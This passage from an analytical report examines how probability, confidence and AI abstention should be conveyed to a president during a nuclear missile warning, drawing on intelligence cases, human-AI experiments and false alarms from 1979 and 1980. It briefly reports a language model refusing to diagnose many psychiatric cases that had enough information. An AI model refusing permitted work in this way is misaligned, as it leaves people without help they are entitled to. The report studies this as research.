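If the president would order an action at any probability above 20 percent, the threshold rule given earlier implies that failing to act on a real attack is four times as bad as acting on a false alarm. Acting at once would be a mistake in 700 of the 1,000 cases. Waiting for the radar would lead to 32 mistaken actions and 14 missed attacks, which together are as bad as 88 mistaken actions. Delay does harm too, but on these numbers waiting is still better as long as acting late in a real attack loses less than about half of what never acting would lose. When every sensor has already reported, waiting gains nothing, because the probability might move only to 29 or 31 percent and the president would act either way.

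A report is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. A president who would not launch missiles below 99 percent would not launch at 30 percent or at 90, so this radar report could not lead to a launch by itself. The president also doesn't need to wait for it before taking easy, reversible precautions.

Officers have settled real alarms within a few minutes. A declassified report in the National Security Archive describes two Soviet missiles launched from the Kurile Islands. The projected path of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so officers called a threat assessment conference. They ended it five minutes later, after determining that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. In another case recorded in the archive, officers noticed anomalies within a minute of a false alert and judged it spurious in less than six minutes.

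A submarine missile attack may not allow those minutes. The Senate Armed Services Committee also noted that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts. A president who waited too long might then have less information than before.

### What a confidence rating should convey

Intelligence agencies usually express analytic confidence as low, moderate or high. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that this single scale mixes three separate things:

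- **Reliability of available evidence** is how far a judgment depends on facts about the case and how far on what the analyst already believed.
- **Range of reasonable opinion** is how widely informed people could differ about the probability.
- **Responsiveness to new information** is how much the estimate might change in the time available.

An estimate can rate well on one of these qualities and poorly on another, whether the quality is the reliability of its evidence, the range of reasonable opinion or its responsiveness to new information. Climate forecasts come from detailed simulations, so the evidence behind them is fairly reliable, but different models still give very different results. A forecast of war between the United States and China by 2030 is mostly speculation and leaves plenty of room for disagreement, but another month of study would hardly change it. A president most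 needs to know how responsive each of the two 30 percent warnings is to new information. The usual scale doesn't include responsiveness, so an analyst could reasonably call both of them "moderate confidence".

A high probability can also rest on weak evidence. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Analysts were virtually certain that it was part of a weapons program, but they could find none of the program's other parts, such as a plant to extract plutonium from the fuel. Hayden told Bush he could offer the judgment only with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy of preemption required an imminent threat, and he decided not to strike. He also had time to wait, because analysts believed the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon. Israel bombed the reactor later that year.

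### Keeping probability and confidence apart

The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran explained the difference between likelihood and confidence at the front, but did not apply it. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) reports that the estimate's key judgments used "confidence" 19 times to express probability, and never gave both a probability and a confidence level for the same judgment. For example, the analysts assessed "with moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its nuclear weapons program by mid-2007. A reader could not tell whether they put the chance of a restart closer to 20 percent or 60 percent.

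Since 2015, ODNI's analytic standards, ICD 203, have forbidden analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst may write "An attack is likely. We have low confidence in this judgment", but not "We judge with low confidence that an attack is likely". Under the directive, analysts should also name, where appropriate, the indicators that would change how uncertain a judgment is, which is close to reporting its responsiveness.

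The rule has not ended the confusion. A National Intelligence University paper (2024), written in 2019 and released later, reports that the agencies still disagreed about what confidence levels should depend on, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. It discusses whether the agencies should improve their guidance, rebuild the scale, replace it or leave it alone. The rule would help even less in a spoken briefing, because a listener who hears "Attack likely. Low confidence." may not notice that these are two separate sentences.

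The university's paper also shows how hard the distinction is. In its invented example, analysts say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and that they have low confidence in this judgment. The paper calls this combination nonsensical. But Hayden told Bush something very similar about al-Kibar, and it made sense, because the analysts were relying on what they already believed about Syria. If intelligence professionals disagree about whether "almost certain, low confidence" means anything, a president should not have to work it out in a few minutes. It would be clearer to give the reason: "We are almost certain because of how Syria has behaved, but we have no direct evidence of a weapons program."

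### Does the US assessment level merge the two?

ICD 203 does not govern NORAD's assessment level, and the public record suggests that this level merges probability with analytic confidence. The top level depends on agreement between sensors, which is a fact about the evidence. Yet the assessment is also supposed to determine whether an attack is under way. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Lieutenant-General St-Amand told Canada's defence committee that NORAD determines whether a missile "is an attack or something else". If medium or high confidence triggers an alert to the White House, officials are using the level like a probability that has passed a threshold.

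The merger would do most harm at the bottom of the scale. "No confidence" that an attack is under way could mean that the sensors show there is no attack, or that they have failed and nobody knows whether there is one. The president could stand down in the first case but might want to disperse bombers in the second.

Hayes's extracts offer some evidence against this, because they show that STRATCOM grades sensor coverage separately, so officers could tell a president how much the sensors covered. The unreleased parts of the procedures may also keep the probability of an attack separate from the quality of the evidence. Confusing the two matters little when every sensor indicates an attack, because each confirmation raises both. It is a problem when the sensors all detect a launch whose purpose is unclear, because the president could mistake high confidence in the launch for high confidence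 in an attack.

### The bin Laden estimates

The best documented case of a president receiving conflicting probabilities is the search for Osama bin Laden. In fall 2010, intelligence officials told President Barack Obama that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had followed a man they believed to be his former courier, who had said on the phone that he was "with the same people as before". But the evidence also fitted another terrorist, a drug dealer or some other wealthy recluse. Obama asked for more ways to find out who lived there, but none had settled the question by the following spring.

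*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) draws on journalists' accounts of a March 2011 meeting at which Obama's advisers estimated the chance that Osama bin Laden was at a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team hunting him said 95 percent. Most people said about 80 percent, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60. A few estimates were as low as 40 or even 30 percent, and the lowest came from a "Red Team" whose job was to argue against the evidence.

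Everyone had seen the same intelligence. Morell told Obama that the counterterrorism officers trusted their methods after a run of successes, while he had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons and had become wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and reportedly concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

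Friedman and Zeckhauser think the numbers were easier to interpret than that. If estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent are equally credible, the sensible figure is their average, 69 percent. The Red Team's estimate deserved less weight because the team was told to be skeptical, while the CIA team leader may have been too close to the work to judge it objectively. The analysts were better placed than the president to weigh these biases because they knew more about them. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest appointing a "synthesizer" to judge how credible each estimate is and combine them. In a radio interview with WUSF (2014), Friedman said that Obama should have received one weighted probability and a separate statement of how much confidence people had in it.

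In *The Point Of Probabilities*, Kay disputes that Obama settled on 50/50. In Kay's view, Obama had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and his later remark about "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" shows that he did not find the numbers useful. This reading is plausible, since people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean "I don't know". Even if Kay is right, Obama's choice still depended on how likely bin Laden was to be there. The raid found him, but this doesn't show whose estimate was best, since even something with a 40 percent chance happens fairly often.

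Averaging estimates would be dangerous in a warning center, because it works only when everyone has the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5 percent chance that one country will attack another. The first learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30 percent. The second learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40 percent. The average is 35 percent, but someone who knew both facts should give a higher figure than either analyst did. If the two signs are independent, the odds formula used earlier gives 84 percent. An officer watching satellite data and another watching radar also have different evidence, so a president who averaged their estimates could greatly understate the danger.

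The range of estimates also told Obama nothing about whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser give three invented briefings, each of which puts the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70 percent:

| Briefing | What analysts may think in a month | Benefit of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No new information | 60, 70 or 80 percent, equally likely | Least |
| Small changes | 75% chance of rising to 80 percent, 20% of falling to 50, 5% of learning he is not there | Some |
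| Possible proof | 35% chance of learning he is there, 15% of learning he is not, 50% of no change | Most |

By spring 2011, Obama's position was close to the top row. Intelligence officials had run out of practical ways to learn more, and each week of waiting gave the people in the compound more chance to notice they were being watched. Obama ordered the raid although the estimates were still far apart. At al-Kibar, analysts had been more certain, agreed with one another more and had better evidence, but Bush chose not to strike. The value of waiting can explain this difference, which the strength of the evidence cannot. During a missile warning, an American president would need the same information on a scale of minutes, for example that the estimate is thirty percent and that a radar report due in four minutes will probably settle the question.

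### How officials respond to the three kinds of confidence

In their 2017 study, Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials would use such details. They gave 223 National War College students, mostly mid-career officers and civilian officials, three written scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and a proposal to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. Each scenario gave one of two probabilities, such as 60 or 75 percent that the hostages were in a compound, and described the evidence as strong or weak, the analysts as agreeing or disagreeing, and the estimate as likely or unlikely to change with further investigation. The researchers varied these details at random.

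The officials reacted to all of them. A higher probability, less disagreement and less prospect of change each increased support for acting. Better evidence seemed to do so too, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The prospect of new information affected willingness to wait twice as much as it affected any other answer. This table gives average support for delay on a scale from one to seven:

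| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Disagreement among analysts made no measurable difference when new information could change the estimate, but officials were still reluctant to act on a disputed estimate when it couldn't. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this sensible, and it may be when people have a week to talk through their differences. In a missile warning it could be a serious mistake, because a president whose advisers disagree after all the sensor data is in might keep waiting for information that isn't coming. Telling the president that the advisers disagree is therefore risky unless someone also says whether to expect more information.

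The experiment described confidence in words and set no deadline, although readers of the hostage scenario learned that the rebels might move the hostages. It shows that officials can use these distinctions when they have time to read, but not that a president would take in four pieces of information over the phone.

People also seem able to produce the ratings. Another 1,000 people, recruited online, made political forecasts and rated each on the three kinds of confidence. They gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time, and the differences followed a pattern. For Hillary Clinton's chances in the 2016 election, for example, they thought they had plenty of reliable evidence and were unlikely to change their view, but that reasonable people could disagree. These people had no training, so warning officers could probably learn to make the same distinctions. The study did not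 test whether people make these distinctions accurately.

### What a range means

A range around an estimate can also show how solid it is. The same range can mean different things depending on how it was produced.

Suppose a warning system goes through 300 tests without a false alarm. By the 3/n rule, the 95 percent confidence interval for its false alarm rate runs from 0 to 1 percent. The "95 percent" describes the statistical procedure that produced the interval. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. People commonly misread the figure as a 95 percent chance that this system's rate is below 1 percent.

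A credible interval does have that meaning, but calculating one requires a starting belief. An engineer who began with no view about the false alarm rate would get almost the same interval, 0 to 1 percent. If another engineer started with a belief equivalent to 5 false alarms in 100 earlier tests, the same 300 clean tests would give an interval of 0 to about 2.3 percent. Anyone who receives a credible interval should therefore ask what its author believed beforehand.

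Because there are no past attacks to count, a range such as "10 to 50 percent" in a missile warning would probably be an informal estimate. It might reflect disagreement among officers, different assumptions about the base rate, or how much the figure could change once radar data arrives. Only the last is a reason to wait, and the president would have to guess which one the range reflects.

A range on its own can also mislead people about the probability, because a listener will reasonably take the middle. In the satellite-only warning, an officer who reported "between 2 and 90 percent" would correctly describe the possible radar results, but the middle of that range is 46 percent and the actual estimate is 30. The problem is worse with rare events. If the probability is either 1 in a million or 1 in 100 and both are equally credible, the average is about 1 in 200. Someone who thinks in powers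 of ten would pick 1 in 10,000 as the middle, which is 50 times lower. The officer should always give the best estimate along with the range.

Officials sometimes worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The experiments used facts about subjects such as migration and global warming, and readers did not have to make a decision based on them.

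In weather experiments by Susan Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), participants made decisions as the manager of a road maintenance company, choosing whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a penalty if they froze. Those shown the temperature forecast's uncertainty made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those shown only a single temperature. Participants who received both the uncertainty and a recommendation did best. But participants could learn from repeated forecasts, which a president can't do with nuclear attacks. In a study by Savelli and Joslyn (2013), some people shown a temperature range as a picture mistook its ends for the day's high and low.

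These experiments provide good evidence for being open about uncertainty. They provide much less evidence about ranges around a probability, because they tested ranges for quantities such as temperatures and numbers of people. When told that an event is "between 10 and 50 percent likely", the listener has to think about both how likely the event is and how uncertain that estimate is, which is probably harder.

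### Should a range change a decision that cannot wait?

Suppose no more information can arrive before the deadline. One warning puts the probability of attack at exactly 60 percent, and another puts it somewhere between 40 and 80 percent, with every value in that range equally credible. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the president should treat the two warnings the same way, because the average chance of attack is 60 percent in both.

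Most people don't think this way. The economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that people will pay to avoid unknown odds. Offered a prize for drawing a red marble, they prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles to one with an unknown mix of the two. They prefer the known urn again when the prize is for drawing black. These choices are hard to defend together, because if fewer than half the marbles in the unknown urn are red, more than half are black.

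Friedman and Zeckhauser add that people who adjust a probability to be cautious confuse how likely something is with how bad it would be. Caution would lower the estimated chance that bin Laden was in the compound but raise the estimated chance of a terrorist attack. In a nuclear warning, caution doesn't clearly favor a higher or lower estimate, because ignoring a real attack and launching on a false alarm could both be catastrophic. The president should weigh those outcomes when choosing the threshold for action, without adjusting the probability.

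The argument for taking the range into account is partly moral. In their 2017 study, the same two researchers note that many people think it is wrong for a government to cause harm without solid evidence, however probable its suspicions are. A jury should not convict on a stereotype, even one that makes guilt likely. By this standard, a president should not launch missiles just because a tense crisis has raised the base rate so far that one weak signal pushes the probability over the threshold. Requiring two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before a launch already applies part of this principle. The objection is that people may also die because of the wait if the attack is real, and a strict rule of evidence ignores those deaths.

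Looking at the range also has a practical use, consistent with Friedman and Zeckhauser's logic. They assume that the single figure already includes every source of doubt, but a machine's figure often won't. In the earlier peacetime example, two alarms gave a 99 percent probability of attack if the sensors were independent, but only 9 percent if the second sometimes repeated the first one's false alarms. Software that assumed independence would display 99 percent, but a president who considered the two assumptions equally credible should act on 54 percent, the average of the two.

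*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* raises the question of how much such doubts should matter when the decision could start an accidental nuclear war. The most defensible answer is that they should change the probability once, through the averaging, and not count again as a reason to hold back. This would be easier if the officers who know the sensors did the averaging before the president heard the number. If they haven't, the president needs to hear both figures and the assumption behind each: "99 percent if the two sensors are independent, 9 percent if they share a fault."

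## When the system declines to judge

A system that must always answer will sometimes guess, and a leader can't tell the guess from a sound judgment. Designers can instead let it abstain or report that its evidence or competence is insufficient. Computer scientists call this selective prediction. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should reject a case.

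### When a system should abstain

Chow's rule compares the expected penalty for answering with the penalty for abstaining. Suppose every wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and every abstention a penalty of d. If the more probable class has an 85 percent chance of being correct, the expected penalty for answering is 0.15. The system should answer only if the expected penalty is no higher than d, so the more probable class must have a probability of at least 1 − d.

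When an abstention is a tenth as bad as a mistake (d = 0.1), the system reports "attack" if the probability of attack is at least 90 percent, reports "no attack" if it is at most 10 percent, and abstains in between. If d is above 0.5, the system never abstains, because the more probable of the two answers is wrong at most half the time.

In missile warning the two mistakes have different costs. Let p be the probability of attack, F the cost of wrongly reporting "attack", M the cost of wrongly reporting "no attack", and D the cost of abstaining. Each answer then has its own threshold:

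- Report "attack" if p is at least 1 − D/F.
- Report "no attack" if p is at most D/M.
- Abstain if p lies between the two.

The table sets the cost of abstaining at 1.

| Cost of a false "attack" | Cost of a false "no attack" | Report "no attack" up to | Report "attack" from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

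In the earlier example, a single peacetime alarm meant a 1 percent chance of attack. At that probability, the system would report "no attack" under the first two rows and abstain under the last two.

The rule works only if p is a real probability of attack. If engineers apply it to a raw confidence score and d is 0.1, the system reports an attack at a score of 0.97, even if the classifier learned from simulations full of attacks and the true probability is 0.003 percent. The rule also fails to flag unfamiliar inputs that get a high score in the wrong category. Catching those requires a separate check of whether the input resembles the training data.

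### How often a system answers and how often it is right

A system that abstains more often is usually right more often when it does answer. Bondi and colleagues built a system that could abstain when identifying which photos from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained animals. They tried many pairs of thresholds to find the one that made the combined AI and human judgments most accurate at an acceptable rate of abstention.

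The team chose a referral rate of about 1 percent. Out of roughly 150,000 test images, the system passed 1,297 to people. The AI was right on 97.8 percent of the images it kept but only 57.7 percent of those it passed on, so the thresholds did pick out the hard cases. The team estimated that people would have to review about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000.

These measures can mislead when the important event is rare. The warning system described earlier processed a million readings and raised 101 alarms, only one of them real. If it reported "no attack" for every other reading and abstained on all 101 alarms, it would answer 99.99 percent of the time and never be wrong. It would still be useless, because it would never judge whether an alarm was real. A buyer should ask how often the system abstains once a sensor has raised an alarm.

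### Returning a list of possible answers

Instead of refusing outright, a system can list every label that the evidence leaves open. Conformal prediction is a popular way to build such lists, which researchers call prediction sets. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the usual procedure, which works like this for lists that should contain the correct label 90 percent of the time:

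1. Engineers set aside labelled examples that they did not use for training, say 99 of them.
2. For each example, they subtract the classifier's score for the correct label from 1. A high result means the classifier did badly.
3. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new reading, the system lists every label with a score of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

If a new reading scores 0.60 for "ballistic missile", 0.30 for "space launch" and 0.10 for "solar reflection", the list contains "ballistic missile" and "space launch". A list of all three labels would amount to an abstention.

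The 90 percent figure comes from ranking the new reading's result together with those of the 99 examples. If the new reading is the same kind of case as the examples, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. Whenever it is, the correct label is on the list. The scores don't need to be calibrated for this to work.

Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) broke this assumption by adding effects such as blur, snow and frost to photographs. Lists built to include the correct label 95 percent of the time did so only about 80 percent of the time on the altered images, even though their median length grew from 15 labels on hard images to between 41 and 63. An enemy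 who jams radars or fires a new type of missile would also break the assumption.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90 percent is an average over all cases. Hullman and colleagues note that applied researchers occasionally misread it as a measure of uncertainty for an individual case. The average guarantees very little about rare events. If one reading in a million is an attack, a system could leave "attack" off every list and still include the correct label 999,999 times in a million. A separate guarantee for attacks would require examples of real attacks.

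A list also doesn't show how probable each label is. "Test launch or attack" would look the same whether the chance of attack was 25 percent or 75 percent.

Lists can still help people. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave 450 people one of three tasks, such as identifying an object in a picture shown for 0.22 seconds. Some had no help, some saw the AI's top three labels, and some saw conformal lists of varying length. People with conformal lists were more accurate on every task than people with the top three labels, but not consistently faster. The conformal lists helped most when they contained a single label. Participants learned the correct answer after each trial, so they could work out how far to trust the lists, but a warning crew could not learn this from attacks.

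The experiment with altered photographs, which had 600 participants, produced more mixed results. Lists were no better than simpler displays for easy images, but short lists helped with unfamiliar ones. In missile warning, a list would be most useful for ruling out explanations, as in "a real launch, either a test or an attack, and not a sensor fault", but it would still need a probability beside it.

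### What people do when an AI abstains

Designers often assume that when an AI abstains, people decide as they would have without it. Experiments show that they don't.

Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people 80 of the images that the AI had declined to judge. Accuracy was 58.4 percent when people saw only the image and 61.9 percent when they also learned that the AI had deferred to them, perhaps because they then concentrated harder. Revealing the AI's uncertain prediction made people less accurate on average. When people saw a wrong prediction and weren't told that the AI had deferred, their accuracy fell to 41.9 percent, worse than guessing. The researchers had chosen images so that half the predictions were wrong, and they don't expect the same pattern in every task. Still, a crew may judge less accurately if it sees the AI's prediction after the AI has abstained.

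In a hospital study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a more worrying effect. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients who might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. An AI rated the likelihood of each condition. For one group, the researchers hid the AI's wrong ratings, along with a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions whose ratings were selected for hiding.

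| | No AI | AI rating shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Abstention removed the unnecessary treatment that the wrong ratings had caused, but clinicians still missed more illness than they did without the AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took "defers" to mean "no diagnosis". Yet everyone in that group had first ticked a box confirming that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition. Another possible explanation is that the ratings still on the screen drew attention to other illnesses. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed, but it would probably have increased both kinds of error.

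Missed illness rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and by only 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference properly. If the difference is real, training would help, though few presidents would have had any.

Abstention can also change how people treat the system's later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions with an AI's help. For some participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. On the last two decisions, people who considered themselves experts accepted the AI's advice 53.3 percent of the time if it had abstained earlier, compared with 38.2 percent if it had always advised. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1 percent if it had abstained and 73.4 percent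 if it had not, a difference that could be chance.

The researchers had told people that the AI would advise when its input was beneficial, but it abstained at random, so it gained credibility with the confident users without showing any judgment. Part of the gap may have come from the comparison group, where the AI twice recommended an alternative that could not be better than the person's own choice. Warning officers are also likely to consider themselves experts. After years of watching a system abstain in drills, they might be more inclined to believe its first report of an attack, whether or not it had abstained for good reasons.

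### How reliably current models abstain

Language models, which might be used to combine sensor data with written intelligence, are still poor at recognizing when to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that even the best models of the time struggled, that larger models did no better, and that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining.

Allowing a model to abstain doesn't ensure that it will do so when it should. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested models on psychiatric cases and told them they could abstain. Most still gave a diagnosis in over 60 percent of the cases that experts considered too incomplete for one, and Gemma-3-27B did so in over 90 percent. Mistral-3.1-24B made this mistake less often but refused to diagnose nearly 60 percent of the cases that contained enough information.

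*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models with questions about items added to the video game Minecraft too recently to appear in the models' reference documents. Some models denied that the items existed. One replied that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give no protection. The same error would be especially dangerous in missile warning, where software could report that a new type of missile is not a missile because it matches no known one.

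Newer and larger models were no more likely to answer "I don't know." When the models had no documents to consult, turning on step-by-step reasoning made 8 of the 13 models tested with and without it less likely to give that answer, and denials replaced most of the lost "I don't know" answers. Supplying one round of relevant documents made nearly all models more likely to answer "I don't know," but letting them search for more usually reversed part of that increase. Extra material can apparently lead a model to answer as if its information were complete when the key fact is still missing.

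Refusals can also be slow. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models reasoned for at least as long about questions they should have declined as about questions they could answer. A warning crew could wait for that reasoning to finish and still get no answer.

Training can improve how a model abstains. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewarded a small model both for abstaining and for correctly identifying the missing information. The trained model handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger models. Identifying the missing information is the more important skill in a warning, because a crew that reads "no judgment, the radar has not reported" knows what to look for.

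### Who receives the refusal

The volunteers in the wildlife study could see the picture and the clinicians had the patient's file, but a president has neither the infrared images nor the training to read them. An abstention should therefore go first to the crews and analysts who can examine the raw data, and the president should hear it together with their findings. This is impossible if an upgrade has removed their access to the data, as in the fictional case Falcone and colleagues describe.

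The wording also has to keep people from mistaking a refusal to judge for a judgment. The phrase "no confidence that this is an attack" is ambiguous, and the hospital study, the closest evidence on how people would interpret it, suggests that some would hear "no attack". But that finding may not apply here, because missing an illness is very different from missing an attack, and a frightened listener might instead assume that an attack is under way. "We cannot tell whether this is an attack" and "we judge that this is not an attack" are harder to confuse with each other.

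Hayes notes that when an operator polls the participants in a US military conference call for theater warning and one does not reply, the operator announces "Nothing Heard" and continues down the list. Everyone on the call then knows that the participant has not confirmed the report.

### When silence looks like an attack

An enemy planning a nuclear strike might first try to blind the other side's sensors, so officers may see a failed sensor as a sign of attack. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the *Appendix and Supplement* to their study of inadvertent nuclear war, quote Blair's account of this problem at NORAD, where officers worried that saboteurs might have caused an unexplained outage. They considered the threat serious enough to justify treating an outage in a nuclear crisis as "a positive indication of attack".

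Blair also wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two of them could justify a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack. The loss of one sensor to presumed hostile action could then have counted as the second source, justifying high confidence although no sensor had detected a missile. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar danger in Russia, whose doctrine allows leaders to consider a first strike after an attack on key parts of the early warning system. These accounts are decades old, and current procedures may differ.

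An outage is some evidence of attack, but usually much weaker evidence than an alarm. For illustration, suppose an enemy would disable a certain sensor before half of all attacks, and the sensor fails for ordinary reasons on 1 day in 100. The likelihood ratio of an outage is then 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, compared with 9,900 for the alarm in the earlier example. If the chance of attack in a crisis is 1 in 1,000 per day, an outage raises it to about 5 percent, while an alarm raises it to 91 percent. Officers who treated an outage like an alarm would greatly overestimate the danger. Several unexplained failures at once would be stronger evidence, unless they shared an ordinary cause such as a power cut.

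Jamming could make a system's data unusable and cause it to abstain, so abstentions might become more common just before an attack, but bad weather or a software update could have the same effect. A bare "no judgment" leaves the crew to guess the cause. STRATCOM's rules for theater warning offer a better model. Hayes reports that when a change in a unit's capability lasts, or will probably last, more than two minutes, the unit must immediately report the outage, its cause and when it expects to be working again. It must also report when the outage ends.

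### Reporting blindness in colors

STRATCOM's red, yellow and green ratings already let crews report what their sensors cannot cover. STRATCOM rates infrared and radar separately, then uses both ratings to show where it could confirm a launch with two kinds of sensor.

These ratings help an officer interpret the absence of an alarm. Suppose an attack would come from one launch site, equally likely to be anywhere in the threat area, and the sensors detect every launch within their coverage. With 75 percent coverage, the minimum for green, the absence of an alarm cuts the odds of an attack to a quarter of what they were. With 20 percent coverage, which rates red, it cuts them only to four-fifths, so "nothing detected" offers little reassurance.

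But a quarter of an area marked green can still be uncovered, and the color alone doesn't show which quarter. The color also measures only whether sensors can cover the area, so it doesn't indicate whether the software might misread what they detect.

In the theater system, each unit rates its sensors, processors and communications, and its overall rating is the worst of the three. Designers could add a fourth rating for the software's competence, which would turn red when the data no longer resembled the examples the software was trained on. A screen could then show red even though every satellite was working. The new rating would need its own tests, because it would stay green if the software failed to recognize unfamiliar data.

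### When abstention buys time

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a study of medical AI, distinguishes two ways a model can abstain. It can ask for more information about the patient, or it can hand the case to a clinician. In missile warning, asking means waiting for radar data, and handing over means having an analyst examine the data. Either is worthwhile only if it can produce something useful before the deadline.

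The supplement by Barrett and colleagues has rough figures for the time available to check a warning. Their model assumes that officers take one to six minutes on average to resolve a first-level alert. Under a policy that requires confirmation from two kinds of sensor, an American president in the model has 8 to 22.5 minutes to decide about land-based missiles. For submarine missiles, the president has at most 2.5 minutes and most likely none. If the system abstained, there would therefore usually be time to check a warning of land-based missiles, but seldom one of submarine missiles.

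Barrett and colleagues point out that leaders must decide despite the uncertainty if an alert is still unresolved when time runs out. If the system abstains at that point, it only deprives them of advice. The president could still choose to ride out the attack, but without knowing whether the system had found weak evidence, strong evidence or none.

Chow's rule doesn't handle time pressure well. Abstaining does little harm while a radar report is on its way but a lot near the deadline, so D, the penalty for abstaining, rises as time passes. The range in which the system abstains shrinks, and the system could eventually switch from "no judgment" to "attack" without any new evidence. A president would naturally think that it had detected something.

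A system that must choose a label may have to abstain when the evidence is evenly balanced, but one that reports probabilities need not. "Forty percent, and no more data is coming" is useful advice that "no judgment" would discard. Abstention makes more sense when the number would be meaningless because a sensor has failed or the input is unlike anything in the training data. The message should then give the reason, what the working sensors show, and whether anyone can find out more in time: "The software cannot give an estimate because this missile is unlike any in its training data. Radar confirms one object, and analysts will report in three minutes."

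## How confidence changes as a warning is passed up the chain

A leader rarely sees what a warning system displays. Officers describe the screen on a conference call, an aide on the call tells an adviser, and the adviser decides what to tell the president. Any of them can leave out a doubt, add one, or report a guess as fact.

The table covers seven alarms from 1979 to 1983. Most of the American details come from White House and Pentagon papers, many of which appear in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Most of the officials who wrote these papers already knew that the alarm was false.

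| Date | What the display showed | How far the report went | What corrected it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A submarine missile (really a space object) | Threat assessment conference | Not stated | Not stated |
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack, with over 200 submarine missiles | Threat assessment conference, perhaps the national security adviser | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Under 6 minutes |
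| 14 March 1980 | Two real missiles, one possibly heading for North America | Threat assessment conference, with a White House aide listening | Both were landing in Soviet territory | 5 minutes from the start of the conference |
| 28 May 1980 | False missile data | No action | Staff recognized an anomaly | 6 seconds |
| 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200 submarine missiles | Threat assessment conference | Sensors detected nothing | About 30 minutes for the whole incident |
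| 6 June 1980 | Almost the same false data | Below a threat assessment conference | Not stated | Not stated |
| September 1983 | An apparent US launch | A Soviet duty officer | His own judgment | Not stated |

The October 1979 alarm began when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered an incoming space object as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. The Archive's brief account doesn't mention any stated confidence, and the label didn't indicate that the object might be something falling from orbit.

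In the American alarms, officers seem to have expressed their concern mainly through the type of conference they called. A threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president, means only that they want to evaluate a possible threat. But an official who hears that one is under way could easily conclude that an attack is likely.

### The alarm of 9 November 1979

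On 9 November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the data came from test software and reached the display in a way NORAD could not reproduce.

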